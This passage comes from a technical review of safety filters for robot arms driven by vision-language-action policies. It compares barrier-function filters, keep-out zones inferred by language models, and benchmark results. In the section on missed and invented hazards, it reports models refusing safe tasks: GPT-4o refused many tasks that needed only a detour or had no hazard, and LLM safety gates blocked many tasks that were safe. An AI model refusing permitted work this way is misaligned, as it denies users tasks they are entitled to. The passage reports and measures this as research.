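| VLPSA | 52.1% | 3.4% | 39.1% | 5.4% |

VLPSA eliminated most of the unsafe episodes that remained with AEGIS, but the number of safe failures doubled. Whether that is an improvement depends on the obstacle. A robot that often fails to finish its task near a glass vase may be preferable to one that often breaks the vase, but the choice is less clear with a milk carton.

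The similar totals also hide large differences between task groups:

| Task group | Avoidance, AEGIS | Avoidance, VLPSA | Safe success, AEGIS | Safe success, VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 70.5% | 89.8% | 59.8% | 66.5% |
| Goal | 88.2% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Object | 73.5% | 94.2% | 55.0% | 38.2% |
| Long | 59.8% | 94.0% | 26.0% | 50.2% |

VLPSA nearly doubled safe success on the Long tasks, but on the Goal tasks it avoided no more collisions than AEGIS and completed far fewer tasks.

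Much of VLPSA's protection comes from guarding the held object. When the filter guarded the whole arm but not the object in the gripper, avoidance dropped from 91.2% to 76.7% and safe success to 38.0%, well below AEGIS. One likely reason for the gap with AEGIS is that its ellipsoid is large enough to cover part of what the gripper carries. In Zhen and colleagues' rerun of AEGIS, one semi-axis of that ellipsoid grew from 11 to 20 cm for orange juice, milk and alphabet soup.

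The studies differ on how much it matters to guard links other than the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that most of the avoidable collisions in SafeLIBERO involve the gripper. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with still obstacles, adding the wrist and forearm to a gripper-only filter reduced collisions from 31.31% to 25.19%. Zhen and colleagues' WBAG gained nearly 30 points from guarding the rest of the arm. But they counted disturbances to every object outside the task, so there were more objects for the elbow to hit. They also fitted the gripper more tightly, so their gripper-only version had less padding to keep the rest of the arm away.

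Guarding more objects can make a task harder if the shapes around them are crude. When Zhen and colleagues extended the gripper-only ellipsoid filter from the added obstacle to all objects outside the task, the share of episodes without a disturbance rose from 72.94% to 82.75%, but safe success fell from 55.56% to 46.25%. WBAG, which replaces the ellipsoids with closer-fitting distance fields and guards the whole arm, avoided disturbances in 97.38% of episodes and reached 59.38% safe success. Under the same rules, the policy alone scored 21.25% and 19.00% on these two measures.

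### The multi-link shield: hazards that move

Agarwal and Raghunathan kept AEGIS's method of naming the hazard and fitting an ellipsoid to it, but they guard the arm with five ellipsoids instead of one. Three cover the forearm, one the wrist and one the gripper. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded, as does anything the gripper holds. Their shield also follows the hazard using optical flow, which tracks a patch of pixels from one camera image to the next. Every 0.25 s, it shifts the centre of the hazard's ellipsoid by the distance the pixels have moved, without changing the ellipsoid's size or orientation. This assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and does not turn much.

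The moving-hazard tests have six conditions. The hazard stands still, circles with a radius of 25 mm, shuttles back and forth over 300 mm, or moves 50, 150 or 300 mm in one direction and stops. When it moves, its scripted speed is 5 cm/s. The table gives averages over the six conditions. "Contact" covers only collisions in which the simulator recorded the robot touching the hazard.

| Filter | Collisions | Contact | Task success | Safe success |
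|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 53.85% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 31.86% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Multi-link shield | 27.27% | 13.17% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

The shield has a significantly lower collision rate than AEGIS, but its safe success is not significantly higher. With the shield, just under half of the recorded collisions involved contact with the robot. In the rest, something else disturbed the hazard. The held object, which the shield does not guard, may account for some of them.

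*Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) introduced OSCBF, which can filter joint torques instead of gripper motions and chooses corrections that disturb the gripper's task and the arm's posture as little as possible. In simulation, it enforced 168 safety conditions at once at more than 1,000 commands per second. Its weak results here are little evidence against filtering torques, because Agarwal and Raghunathan ran it with its original settings and arm model, a set of spheres that doesn't reach the open fingertips. In the 300 mm one-way condition, replacing the hazard's ellipsoid with an enclosing sphere also reduced OSCBF's collisions from 31.73% to 25.80%, which is not significantly different from the shield's 22.44%.

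In these tests, the unfiltered policy collided in 83.49% of episodes when the hazard stood still but in only 45.99% when it moved 300 mm in one direction, probably because the motion took it out of the arm's path. The tests therefore mainly show whether a filter can keep up with a drifting object, and tell us less about whether it can dodge one. They do not show how the shield would cope with a person's hand.

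The barrier program also leaves out the hazard's own velocity. With α = 10 per second and continuous tracking, a hazard approaching at 5 cm/s can push the clearance up to 5 mm below its intended minimum. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s can push it up to 16 cm below that minimum, and moves 40 cm between tracker updates.

### Where the protection gets lost

Agarwal and Raghunathan replaced parts of their system with exact information from the simulator to find out which errors cause collisions. They ran this test in the 300 mm one-way condition, where an outdated estimate does the most harm.

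| What the filter knows about the hazard | Collisions | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% | 67.63% | 42.15% |
| Estimate frozen at the start | 30.29% | 58.81% | 45.51% |
| New detection at fixed intervals | 30.13% | 58.97% | 45.83% |
| One detection, then optical flow (the full system) | 22.44% | 64.58% | 56.41% |
| One detection, then the true motion | 20.19% | 68.59% | 60.90% |
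| Exact shape and true motion | 18.43% | 65.87% | 60.10% |

A frozen estimate of the hazard's position, made only at the start, gives 57% of the reduction in collisions that exact information gives, while the full system, which keeps tracking the hazard, gives 85%. The frozen estimate also lowers task success, presumably because the arm detours around a place the hazard has already left. Part of the gap in the table may come from different captions for the hazard, but tracking still helped in a separate test that used the same caption throughout. Collisions stayed between 22.76% and 24.84% when the tracker updated at least once per second, and reached 29.97% when it updated every 4 s. *Your Model Already Knows* also reports that estimates made only at the start fail against moving obstacles.

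In scenes with still hazards, the researchers tested misplacement by shifting the hazard's ellipsoid away from the hazard. The filter kept 92.0% of its benefit with an error of 25 mm and 72.6% with an error of 50 mm. When they left the ellipsoid in place and moved the hazard instead, the filter kept 82.1% at 25 mm but only 27.6% at 50 mm. The median error when fitting a still hazard is 20.8 mm, so the usual fitting error is tolerable, but untracked movement of a few centimetres is not.

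In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but incorrect name, so the filter guarded a different object. Correcting the captions left the overall collision rate unchanged at 22.44%, so the problem doesn't show up in the average. It could still matter a great deal in practice because the same wrong phrase came up each time, and a robot that repeatedly misnames an object will keep leaving it unprotected.

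Detecting the hazard again at intervals and refitting its shape, instead of tracking pixels, did not help. To avoid switching to another object, the software rejected any new position more than 50 mm from the last accepted one. This also ruled out correct detections once the hazard had moved farther than that, and in 440 of the 624 episodes the software accepted no update. When the hazard stood still, repeated refitting raised collisions by 8.81 percentage points over a frozen estimate, because the fitted shape changed from one image to the next.

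Even with the exact shape and true motion, the arm collided in 18.43% of episodes, so better perception could have prevented less than a fifth of the full system's collisions in this condition. *VLSA* attributes AEGIS's remaining collisions mainly to perception and adds that unguarded links sometimes collide, an explanation this result qualifies. When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave a gripper-only filter exact information about the hazard, the arm still collided in 21.94% of episodes. Extending the filter to the wrist and forearm reduced this to 14.44%.

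Filtering made the remaining collisions milder. When the arm hit a stationary hazard, it moved the hazard by a median of 147.7 mm with the unfiltered policy and 32.5 mm with the multi-link filter.

### What the guarantees assume

Each filter comes with a proof that covers an idealised system. Every tested system departs from that ideal, so the collisions in the tests do not contradict the proofs.

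| Filter | What the proof guarantees | Main assumptions | How the tested system departs from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The gripper never touches the named obstacle | The filter has identified the right object, both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent, and the gripper starts clear | Names can be wrong, and discarding the outermost 20% of depth points can cut off part of the obstacle |
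| VLPSA | The arm and the held object touch no obstacle | The map covers every obstacle, the object stays fixed in the grip, and the arm follows its velocity commands | Cameras miss hidden surfaces, objects slip, and contact disturbs the arm's motion |
| Multi-link shield | The five ellipsoids stay clear of a hazard that does not move | The filter knows the exact shapes and positions, adjusts commands continuously and always finds a solution | Hazards move, commands come 20 times per second, and some programs have no solution |
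| WBAG | The modelled arm and the held object keep their clearance | The filter finds the exact closest points on convex shapes and never relaxes a constraint | The search for closest points is approximate, and the filter may relax constraints |

Grasping is a weak point for any filter that guards held objects. An object on a table is touching the table when the gripper grasps it, so once the software counts the object as part of the arm, the arm's clearance from the table is zero, or negative if the table has a margin. Wilkinson and colleagues rely on the barrier condition to bring the object back into the safe region, as it would an arm that starts inside the margin. Zhen and colleagues exempt the supporting surface, but their guarantee does not cover the moment of grasping, because the grasped object may already be too close to something else.

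Wilkinson and colleagues identify three causes of VLPSA's remaining collisions. The cameras may never see an obstacle, for example when another object hides it. The held object may slip so far in the gripper that the sample points no longer surround it. The third cause is specific to the simulator, which calculates contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible ones. The arm can bump into an invisible surface, stop following its commands accurately, and then hit the real object.

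For this reason, Wilkinson and colleagues excluded recorded contacts in which the visible shapes did not overlap. The exclusion could have favoured VLPSA, since 59% of its recorded collisions were of this kind, compared with 11% for the unfiltered policy. However, the statistically clear differences between the methods were the same under the original 1 mm test.

A filter also needs a rule for situations in which no command satisfies all its constraints. AEGIS largely avoids the problem because it has only one constraint. The others handle it in different ways:

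- The multi-link shield sends the policy's original command to the arm without any correction, and records that it did so. Protection therefore disappears in exactly those situations where the constraints are hardest to meet.
- WBAG relaxes its constraints at a heavy penalty. Morton and Pavone recommend the same for OSCBF and say that it "enforces (but does not guarantee) safety in most cases".
- The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* makes an emergency stop. This prevents the arm from driving into a still obstacle but not a moving obstacle from hitting the arm.

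### When a filter pushes the policy off course

In many filtered episodes, the arm avoids collisions but fails its task. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary hazards, these safe failures rose from 1.50% of episodes without a filter to 21.94% with the multi-link filter.

The policy learned from demonstrations in scenes without the added obstacles. When a filter corrects its motion, the arm can end up in a position that was rare in those demonstrations, which is a form of distribution shift. *VLSA* describes AEGIS lifting the gripper over an obstacle to heights that were rare in the training data, after which the policy behaved erratically and did not return to the target. In the multi-link tests, the policy also issued ten actions at a time, which took half a second to carry out, and it could not respond to a correction until they were finished.

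Wilkinson and colleagues saw a related failure. After VLPSA had pushed the arm off its path, the policy sometimes tried to pick up the wrong object, and the filter blocked the arm from touching it. In other cases the arm was carrying something and needed a long detour, but every motion the policy proposed led towards the obstacle.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, try to lead the policy back. Their method adds up the motions in the policy's current group of actions to predict the gripper's path. If the path runs into the obstacle's ellipsoid, the software constructs one route around the left side and one around the right, each with three waypoints: where to leave the path, where to pass the obstacle and where to rejoin the path. It then chooses the route with the higher score:

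score = C + P − 0.3 L − 0.5 D

C rewards clearance, P rewards progress along the policy's own path, L penalizes long detours and D penalizes straying from the policy's path. The quadratic program then balances staying close to the policy's command against moving towards the next waypoint. The barrier condition still applies in full, so the route can influence only the choice among safe commands.

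Compared with AEGIS, this raised avoidance from 64.69% to 69.06% and safe success from 47.19% to 49.69%. The gain in safe success amounts to eight of 320 episodes, with ten episodes per scenario, and could easily be chance. Safe success rose from 41.25% to 55.00% on the Object tasks but fell from 73.75% to 67.50% on the Goal tasks. Park and colleagues explain convincingly why filtered policies get lost, but their experiment is too small to show that a suggested route solves the problem.

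*VLSA* recommends that future work train the policy on the states that a filter creates. Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest reporting the filter's corrections back to the policy so that it can account for them when it plans.

### Trials on real arms

Tests on real robots are few and small. AEGIS was tested on a Franka Panda arm in two tasks, each with two arrangements of obstacles. The paper reports that the unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them, but it doesn't give the number of trials.

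Agarwal and Raghunathan had an SO-101 arm attempt each of four tasks four times with their shield and four times without it. One task was to place a sugar cube in a cup with a bottle or box in the way. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of the 16 shielded episodes and 11 of the 16 unshielded ones. It completed the placement in 11 shielded and 13 unshielded episodes. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in contacts, but a person carried the hazard by hand, so its path varied between episodes. Chance could easily explain the difference in completed placements.

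The whole system ran on a laptop, and the policy took up almost all of the computing time. The barrier calculation took about 2 ms, while each call to the policy took 177 ms, and the arm had to wait for a new call after every ten actions.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested VLPSA on a Franka FR3 arm. They trained Pi0.5 on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl. On a cluttered table, the unfiltered policy completed the task but hit several objects. With VLPSA, it completed the task without a collision. In a longer trial, the arm successfully moved the banana twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and the safety function stayed positive throughout. These trials are demonstrations, and the study gives no failure rate for the real arm.

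This trial also used much more elaborate sensing than the others, with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras around the table. To keep up with moving obstacles, the software combined a coarse 3 cm grid of the whole workspace with a 1 cm grid around the task. In a timing test, each update took 8.5 ms, compared with 262 ms for a 1 cm grid of the entire workspace. Wilkinson and colleagues note that an obstacle can still move too fast for the filter.

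## Can a robot find its own keep-out zones from images and instructions?

A robot can find many of its own keep-out zones in small tabletop scenes, but current systems still miss some hazards and report others that don't exist. In the cup example at the start, a person knew that a full cup should stay out of the space above the laptop. Most of the filters tested on SafeLIBERO had a simpler task, because they took each object's role from the simulator or, like AEGIS in *VLSA*, used a vision-language model to name a single obstacle.

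### From image to zone

Turning an image into a zone takes four steps, and each can add an error:

| Step | How software does it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what matters | A language or vision-language model lists the hazards for the task | The list omits a real hazard or includes a harmless object |
| Locate it | A segmentation network marks the object's pixels, and a depth camera gives their positions | The network marks the wrong object, or the camera sees only one side |
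| Give it a shape and a margin | Software fits a simple shape or extends the measured points upwards | The zone leaves out part of the hazard or blocks free space |
| Exempt what the task must touch | Software removes the target, its destination and the supporting surface from the obstacles | The target stays forbidden, or a fragile object loses its protection |

If each of the four steps succeeds in 95% of cases and the failures are independent, all four succeed in only 81%, so a good list of hazards is not enough. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, for example, a wrong name sometimes made the filter guard the wrong object.

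Searching for an object under several names can reduce such errors. In *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 writes several search phrases for each object, from a bare noun to a longer description, and a segmentation network searches every camera view for them. A second call to GPT-5.5 covers risks such as spilling, dripping and contamination, and adds a margin to every region.

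### No cup of water above a laptop

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for rules that people consider common sense, such as not carrying water over electronics. It works as follows:

1. A camera records 50 to 200 colour and depth images of the scene. Software separates the objects and gives each the closest label from a fixed list of categories.
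2. GPT-4o receives a description of the scene, the name of the held object and the name of one other object. It answers whether a particular spatial relationship between the two is unsafe. The software repeats each question and takes the majority answer. It covers 12 relationships, including above, under and around.
3. Further questions establish whether the arm should approach each object with caution and whether it may rotate the held object.
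4. The software turns the answers into constraints for a barrier filter, which runs 45 times per second.

For a cup of water and a laptop, GPT-4o's answers produce three rules: keep the cup out of the space above the laptop, approach the laptop cautiously, and restrict the cup's rotation.

To turn the spatial rule into a keep-out column, the software copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's workspace and fits a superquadric around both sets. It uses separate superquadrics for the keyboard and the screen to get a closer fit. The barrier is the superquadric's function rather than a true distance. Zhao and colleagues later found that this choice could leave a filter without a solution.

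Caution lowers the rate at which the barrier value h may fall. In one demonstration, the limit was h² normally and h²/4 with caution, so the cautious arm could approach only a quarter as fast from the same position.

The rotation rule penalizes turning fast and turning away from the orientation at pick-up. It is not a strict constraint, so the filter can still tilt the cup when another constraint leaves no better option. The gripper's median rotation speed was 75.39% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge. Rotation speed doesn't measure how far the cup tilted, so this result doesn't show whether the water would have stayed in.

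Brunke and colleagues checked GPT-4o's answers against more than 50 reference constraints. When asked for all the constraints in a single prompt, GPT-4o found 78% of them, but only 29% of the constraints it produced were correct. Asking about one relationship at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. At those rates, GPT-4o would find 99 of 100 real constraints and add 66 false ones. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so accuracy could be lower in an unfamiliar home.

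An operator then steered a Franka FR3 arm through three scenes, with 40 recorded motions per method. The table gives the average share of time steps with at least one broken constraint.

| Objects in the scene | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.06% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.37% | 64.98% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36.29% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65.21% | 51.33% |
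| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.40% | 41.90% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28.07% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.33% | 49.89% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49.07% | 30.85% |

With the semantic filter, every figure was zero. The geometric filter prevents collisions but lets the cup pass above the laptop, because that space is empty. The count used constraints the system itself generated, so the zeros show that the semantic filter enforces the rules it receives, but they don't show whether GPT-4o chose the right rules.

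The filter also corrected learned policies in five kitchen tasks. It kept a metal cup out of a microwave and a pressurised spray can off a stove. In both cases the goal itself was unsafe, so the arm could stay safe only by failing the task. In a small user study, people steering the arm to move a bottle completed 132 transports per hour with the filter and 120 without it. They broke constraints 5% of the time without the filter and never with it. In all these experiments, only the robot and what it held moved.

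### Missed and invented hazards

A language model can't tell from a label such as "laptop" whether the laptop is open. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues therefore give a vision-language model the camera image along with the instruction (*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, 2026). The model first accepts or rejects the task, because some tasks, such as putting a fork in a toaster, are dangerous whatever path the arm takes. If it accepts, it lists pairs of objects and the relationship to avoid, such as a cup above a laptop. It must answer by calling functions from a fixed set, which limits the relationships to above, below, inside, between and collision.

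To build the zone above a laptop, the software extends the laptop's measured points upwards to a fixed height. It then counts the points in each voxel and blurs the counts into a smooth density. The edge of the zone lies where the density equals a chosen fraction of its median value. A smaller fraction moves the edge outwards like a margin, but the margin's width in centimetres depends on the blur and on how densely the camera sampled the object. The software checks the corners, face centres and middle of a box around the held object against this zone.

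Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared the function set with an ordinary written prompt for seven models. They report the share of real hazards that each model missed and an F1 score, which combines missed and invented hazards. These two numbers determine the share of reported hazards that were invented, provided that the miss rate is one minus recall.

| Model | Missed, prompt | Missed, functions | Invented, prompt | Invented, functions |
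|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% | 60.3% | 79% | 63% |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2% | 41.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 23.9% | 48% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 34% | 10% |

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the function set improves hazard detection for most models. The F1 score rose for five of the seven models, but four missed more real hazards when using the functions. Missing a hazard is worse than inventing one, because a miss can leave water on a laptop, while a false alarm only makes the arm take a detour. GPT-6 had the fewest misses with the functions, but the robot experiments used GPT-4o because GPT-6 costs more than four times as much.

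The functions did more to prevent needless refusals. GPT-4o correctly refused three dangerous tasks in all 96 runs, with or without the functions. With an image and a written prompt, it also refused in 78 of 93 runs where a detour would have been enough and in 49 of 90 runs with no hazard. With an image and the functions, it refused in none of these runs. With the functions and a text description instead of the image, it refused in 24 of the detour runs and 30 of the runs with no hazard.

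*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) reports a similar bias towards refusal. The language models in its comparison blocked every unsafe task, but only 57.8% to 71.4% of the tasks they blocked were unsafe. Methods based on fixed constraints missed 26% to 39% of the unsafe tasks. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a compromise in which a small model selects the relevant rules from an explicit list, which grows when an inspection step finds a new hazard.

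Sosa Guzmán and colleagues also measured how well the zones worked during motion, using planned paths instead of a learned policy. These are the simulated results for the three tasks with an avoidable hazard:

| Task | Safe success, obstacle avoidance only | Safe success, generated zones | Task success, generated zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer near a plant | 0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Move a coffee cup next to a laptop | 10.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
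| Carry a raw steak to a cutting board | 0% | 57.6% | 75.8% |

The zones made a large difference, but between 10% and 20% of runs still completed the task unsafely. In harmless versions of the same tasks, the system safely completed 100%, 100% and 90.9% of runs, so the zones rarely prevented it from doing harmless work. On a real arm, it safely completed all five runs with the cup and four of five with the steak, compared with one of five in each case using obstacle avoidance alone. These tests cover only a handful of scenes. The system also takes a single picture at the start, so it cannot respond to a laptop that someone puts down later.

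### Hazards that come into view late

A user can also name the hazard. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a filter for mobile robots that uses a set of templates to convert free-form instructions into constraints. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that follows an instruction to avoid a named object, using camera images rather than exact object positions, and lets the arm touch everything else. Both methods require the user to think of the hazard.

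*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that instead infers rules while a mobile robot explores. For example, it treats the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe. CORE divides the floor into cells and counts how many measured points in each cell it has classified as safe or unsafe. A cell with eight safe points and two unsafe ones has an estimated 80% chance of being safe, so a 90% threshold would exclude it. The barrier function is the signed distance to the edge of the remaining area.

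CORE's guarantee assumes that the system identifies each unsafe region before the robot enters it. This matters for an arm too. If the software doesn't recognise the laptop until the cup is above it, the filter can move the cup away only after the laptop has been at risk.

More images help only if the detector makes different errors on them. If it had an independent 80% chance of detecting a hazard in each image, it would miss the hazard in all three of three images 0.8% of the time. But a glass vase that is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for this by assuming a lower detection rate and setting aside a separate share of risk for scenes where detection fails altogether.

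### Reading the target from the policy's attention

*Your Model Already Knows* presents KNOWS, a filter that uses no separate model to identify the target. It relies on the attention heads of the VLA policy Pi0.5, which give different weights to different patches of the camera image as the network computes an action. The researchers ran four episodes to find the head that put the most weight on the object to be grasped or, during placement, on the destination. They then used that head in all their main tests. KNOWS works as follows:

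1. At the start, a segmentation network finds every movable object, and the software fits an ellipsoid to each.
2. At every control step, the network segments the new image, and the software moves each ellipsoid's centre without changing its shape. If the arm hides an object, its ellipsoid stays at the last known position. Colour matching helps to keep similar tracks apart.
3. The software adds up the attention on each object over several recent images and divides it by the object's area in those images.
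4. If one object's score is clearly the highest, that object becomes the target and the filter ignores it. Otherwise, every object remains an obstacle.
5. A barrier filter keeps the gripper's ellipsoid away from the obstacles.

Dividing by the area keeps a large object from being chosen as the target just because it fills more of the image. If a book covers 40 patches and receives 0.4 of the attention, while a cup covers 5 patches and receives 0.2, the book scores 0.01 and the cup scores 0.04, so the cup is the target.

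Reading the attention takes 0.8 ms because the policy has already computed most of what is needed. The whole filter takes 49.3 ms per step on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors, just under the 50 ms available.

The researchers compared KNOWS with a filter that places one obstacle ellipsoid at the start and never moves it. This filter was meant to represent those that query a vision-language model once, but its ellipsoid came from the simulator's exact labels, so the obstacle was never misidentified. They also added an obstacle to SafeLIBERO that moves in a straight line for 1.5 s and then stops. The table gives averages over the four task groups.

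| Obstacle | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, fixed ellipsoid | Collisions, KNOWS | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, fixed ellipsoid | Safe success, KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% | 11.5% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% | 20.0% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

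With still obstacles, KNOWS collided somewhat more often than the fixed ellipsoid but had nearly the same safe success rate, without using the simulator's labels. With moving obstacles, it cut the collision rate by 44 percentage points. Most of that reduction probably comes from tracking, since the fixed ellipsoid doesn't move with the obstacle. A fairer comparison would be with a method that identifies the obstacle once and then tracks it, as Agarwal and Raghunathan's shield does. The experiment shows that attention can identify a target quickly, but not that it does so better than a separate model.

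Attention also shows what the policy is reaching for, which may not be what the user asked for. If the policy goes for a vase instead of a cup, KNOWS may exempt the vase. The researchers recorded attention in 80 episodes of the Long tasks, 36 of which failed. In random pairs of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had more early attention on the correct target 89% of the time. The researchers suggest using this difference to predict failure, but it also means the signal is weakest when the policy is going wrong.

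### Forbid all occupied space, or select the hazards?

A filter can forbid all occupied space instead of deciding what is dangerous, which gives unfamiliar objects the same protection as familiar ones. But manipulation requires contact. *RE4* (2026) gives an extreme example from a task that ends with the gripper inside a bin. When the filter treated everything the camera saw except the target and the robot as an obstacle, it rejected all 200 candidate motions, although only about half were really obstructed. *RE4* solved this by subtracting a recording of the empty workspace so that only new objects counted as obstacles, but this works only where such a recording exists.

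*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies exempt objects by name. A vision-language model describes the target and destination from the instruction, and a segmentation network finds them in the image. The surface under the target is also exempt. Everything else stays forbidden, including points that the software cannot assign to any object. CarryOn predicts where the gripper and the held object will go, and it stops before the first action that would bring them too close to an obstacle. In 900 test episodes, a version of Pi0.5 already trained on safe demonstrations broke a constraint 52.6% of the time. Adding CarryOn reduced this to 6.1%.

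In some scenes, a robot arm can't reach its goal without touching something. The planner in *IMPACT* uses GPT-4o to grade how poorly each object would tolerate contact, from 0 to 10, and may push objects graded 5 or lower. In one scene, a toy bear got a 3 and a wine glass an 8. In 20 cluttered simulated scenes, the planner succeeded in 73.75% of trials, compared with 15.75% for a version that tried to avoid all contact. It moved objects that people had marked as unsafe to touch by 2.51 cm on average, compared with 1.93 cm for the contact-avoiding version. The researchers designed the scenes to require contact, so the gap in success rates would be smaller on a tidy table. If GPT-4o mistakenly gave a wine glass a 3, the planner would be allowed to push it.

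The choice between these approaches determines what a mistake in naming does:

| Approach | What the software must identify | If it overlooks the object | If it picks the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard selected hazards | Each hazard | The arm can hit the hazard | The real hazard is unguarded, and harmless space is blocked |
| Forbid all occupied space, with exemptions | The target, destination and support | The arm cannot do the task | The arm can hit the wrongly exempted object |
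| Add zones for dangerous pairs | The held object and what it endangers | The cup can pass above the laptop | The arm makes a needless detour |

Forbidding all occupied space, with exemptions for named objects, is the safer default for avoiding collisions, because overlooking a name usually stops the task instead of leaving an object unprotected. The evidence that robots can find these exemptions themselves is weaker than the best benchmark results suggest, because Zhen and colleagues and Wilkinson and colleagues relied on the simulator's labels.

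However, forbidding only occupied space doesn't protect the laptop from a spill, because the space above it is empty. Brunke and colleagues therefore combine collision constraints for every mapped object with extra zones from the language model. If the language model adds no zone above the laptop, the cup can pass over it, but the filter still keeps the arm from hitting the laptop.

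## What do distance costs miss when the danger is not a region of space?

Distance costs miss harm that depends on tilt, force, the motion of connected objects or the order of events. An arm can spill coffee, break a vase or spread bacteria from raw chicken without violating a clearance rule. Engineers can sometimes specify the missing variable by hand. Otherwise, a neural network can learn from recorded failures which situations lead to failure. In small experiments, such networks have prevented many spills and falls, but they need examples of failure and sensors that can detect the danger.

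### Four accidents with ample clearance

| Accident | Why the distance gives no warning | What has to be measured |
|---|---|---|
| A cup tilts and spills | The cup is far from every obstacle | The cup's tilt and acceleration, and how full it is |
| The arm pulls a cloth, and a vase on it falls over | The arm never approaches the vase | The vase's tilt, and whether it stands on the cloth |
| A shopping bag tears as the arm lifts it | The path is clear | The force on the bag, and the force it can bear |
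| The arm cuts raw chicken, then lettuce, and only then washes the knife | Each motion is safe by itself | Whether the knife has been clean since it last touched the chicken |

When a cup tilts, the surface of the liquid in it stays level. In a cup 8 cm wide, liquid 2 cm below the rim reaches the rim at a tilt of 27 degrees, and liquid 1 cm below reaches it at 14 degrees. Turning a 10 cm tall cup by 27 degrees about its centre moves every part of it by less than 3 cm, so its clearance from a laptop 30 cm away hardly changes. An upright cup can also spill if it accelerates sideways. If the liquid is 2 cm below the rim, a steady acceleration of 4.9 m/s² brings it to the rim.

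When a robot arm pulls a cloth with a vase standing on it, a distance cost misses the danger of the vase tipping, whether or not the software counts the cloth as part of the arm. If the software leaves the cloth out, the clearance from the vase grows as the arm pulls away. If it includes the cloth, the clearance is zero from the start and stays zero however hard the arm pulls. A vase with a base 8 cm wide and a centre of mass 15 cm above the cloth starts to tip when the cloth accelerates at 2.6 m/s², provided the vase does not slide. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a related example, in which a robot pulls a mug out of a cupboard too quickly and other dishes fall.

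A bag with 3 kg of groceries pulls on the gripper with 29 N when it hangs still, and with 44 N when the arm accelerates it upwards at 5 m/s². A bag that tears at 40 N would hold during a slow lift but tear during a fast one along the same path.

In the knife case, the arm's positions and speeds can be the same whether the steps happen in a safe or an unsafe order. Only a record of earlier steps distinguishes the two, and ForesightSafety-VLA monitors this kind of variable in its channel for the order of steps.

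### A badly measured region is a different problem

Earlier filters failed when an ellipsoid lay 5 cm from the real obstacle or when another object hid a bottle from the cameras. In those cases distance was the right thing to measure but its value was wrong, so a better camera or a wider margin would help. In the four accidents above, the software could have the exact shape and position of every object and still give no warning.

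Some hazards, such as spilled water, combine the two problems. The keep-out column above the laptop keeps water off the laptop but not off the floor. Brunke and colleagues' filter also restricts the cup's rotation, which is one of the variables that determine whether water spills. But the restriction depends on the label "cup of water", so it is the same for a full cup and a nearly empty one.

### Can every hazard become a region?

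A defender of geometric methods could reply that any hazard is a region if the state includes enough variables. For the cup, let f be the distance from the liquid to the rim, r the cup's inner radius and θ its tilt. The spare tilt is then:

h = arctan(f/r) − θ

A barrier filter can use this h just as it uses spare clearance. At a tilt of 10 degrees, the first cup has 17 degrees to spare. With α = 2 per second, the filter would let the cup tilt further at up to 33 degrees per second. The filter can also handle the knife, using a keep-out zone around the lettuce that applies only while the knife is dirty.

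The reply is correct in principle, but somebody still has to know which variables matter and where the boundary lies. The formula for the cup ignores sloshing and assumes straight sides and no lid. A bag's strength depends on its material and wear, which a camera may not show. For an open bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues point out that even an engineer who knew every position exactly would still have to define the set of failures and model how the arm, the soft bag, the sweets and the table interact, both of which are very hard. The filter also places no limit on any variable that nobody thought of.

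A filter also needs more than the boundary of failure. It has to act before the first sweet falls, because the arm may be unable to stop the sweets once they have started to slide.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

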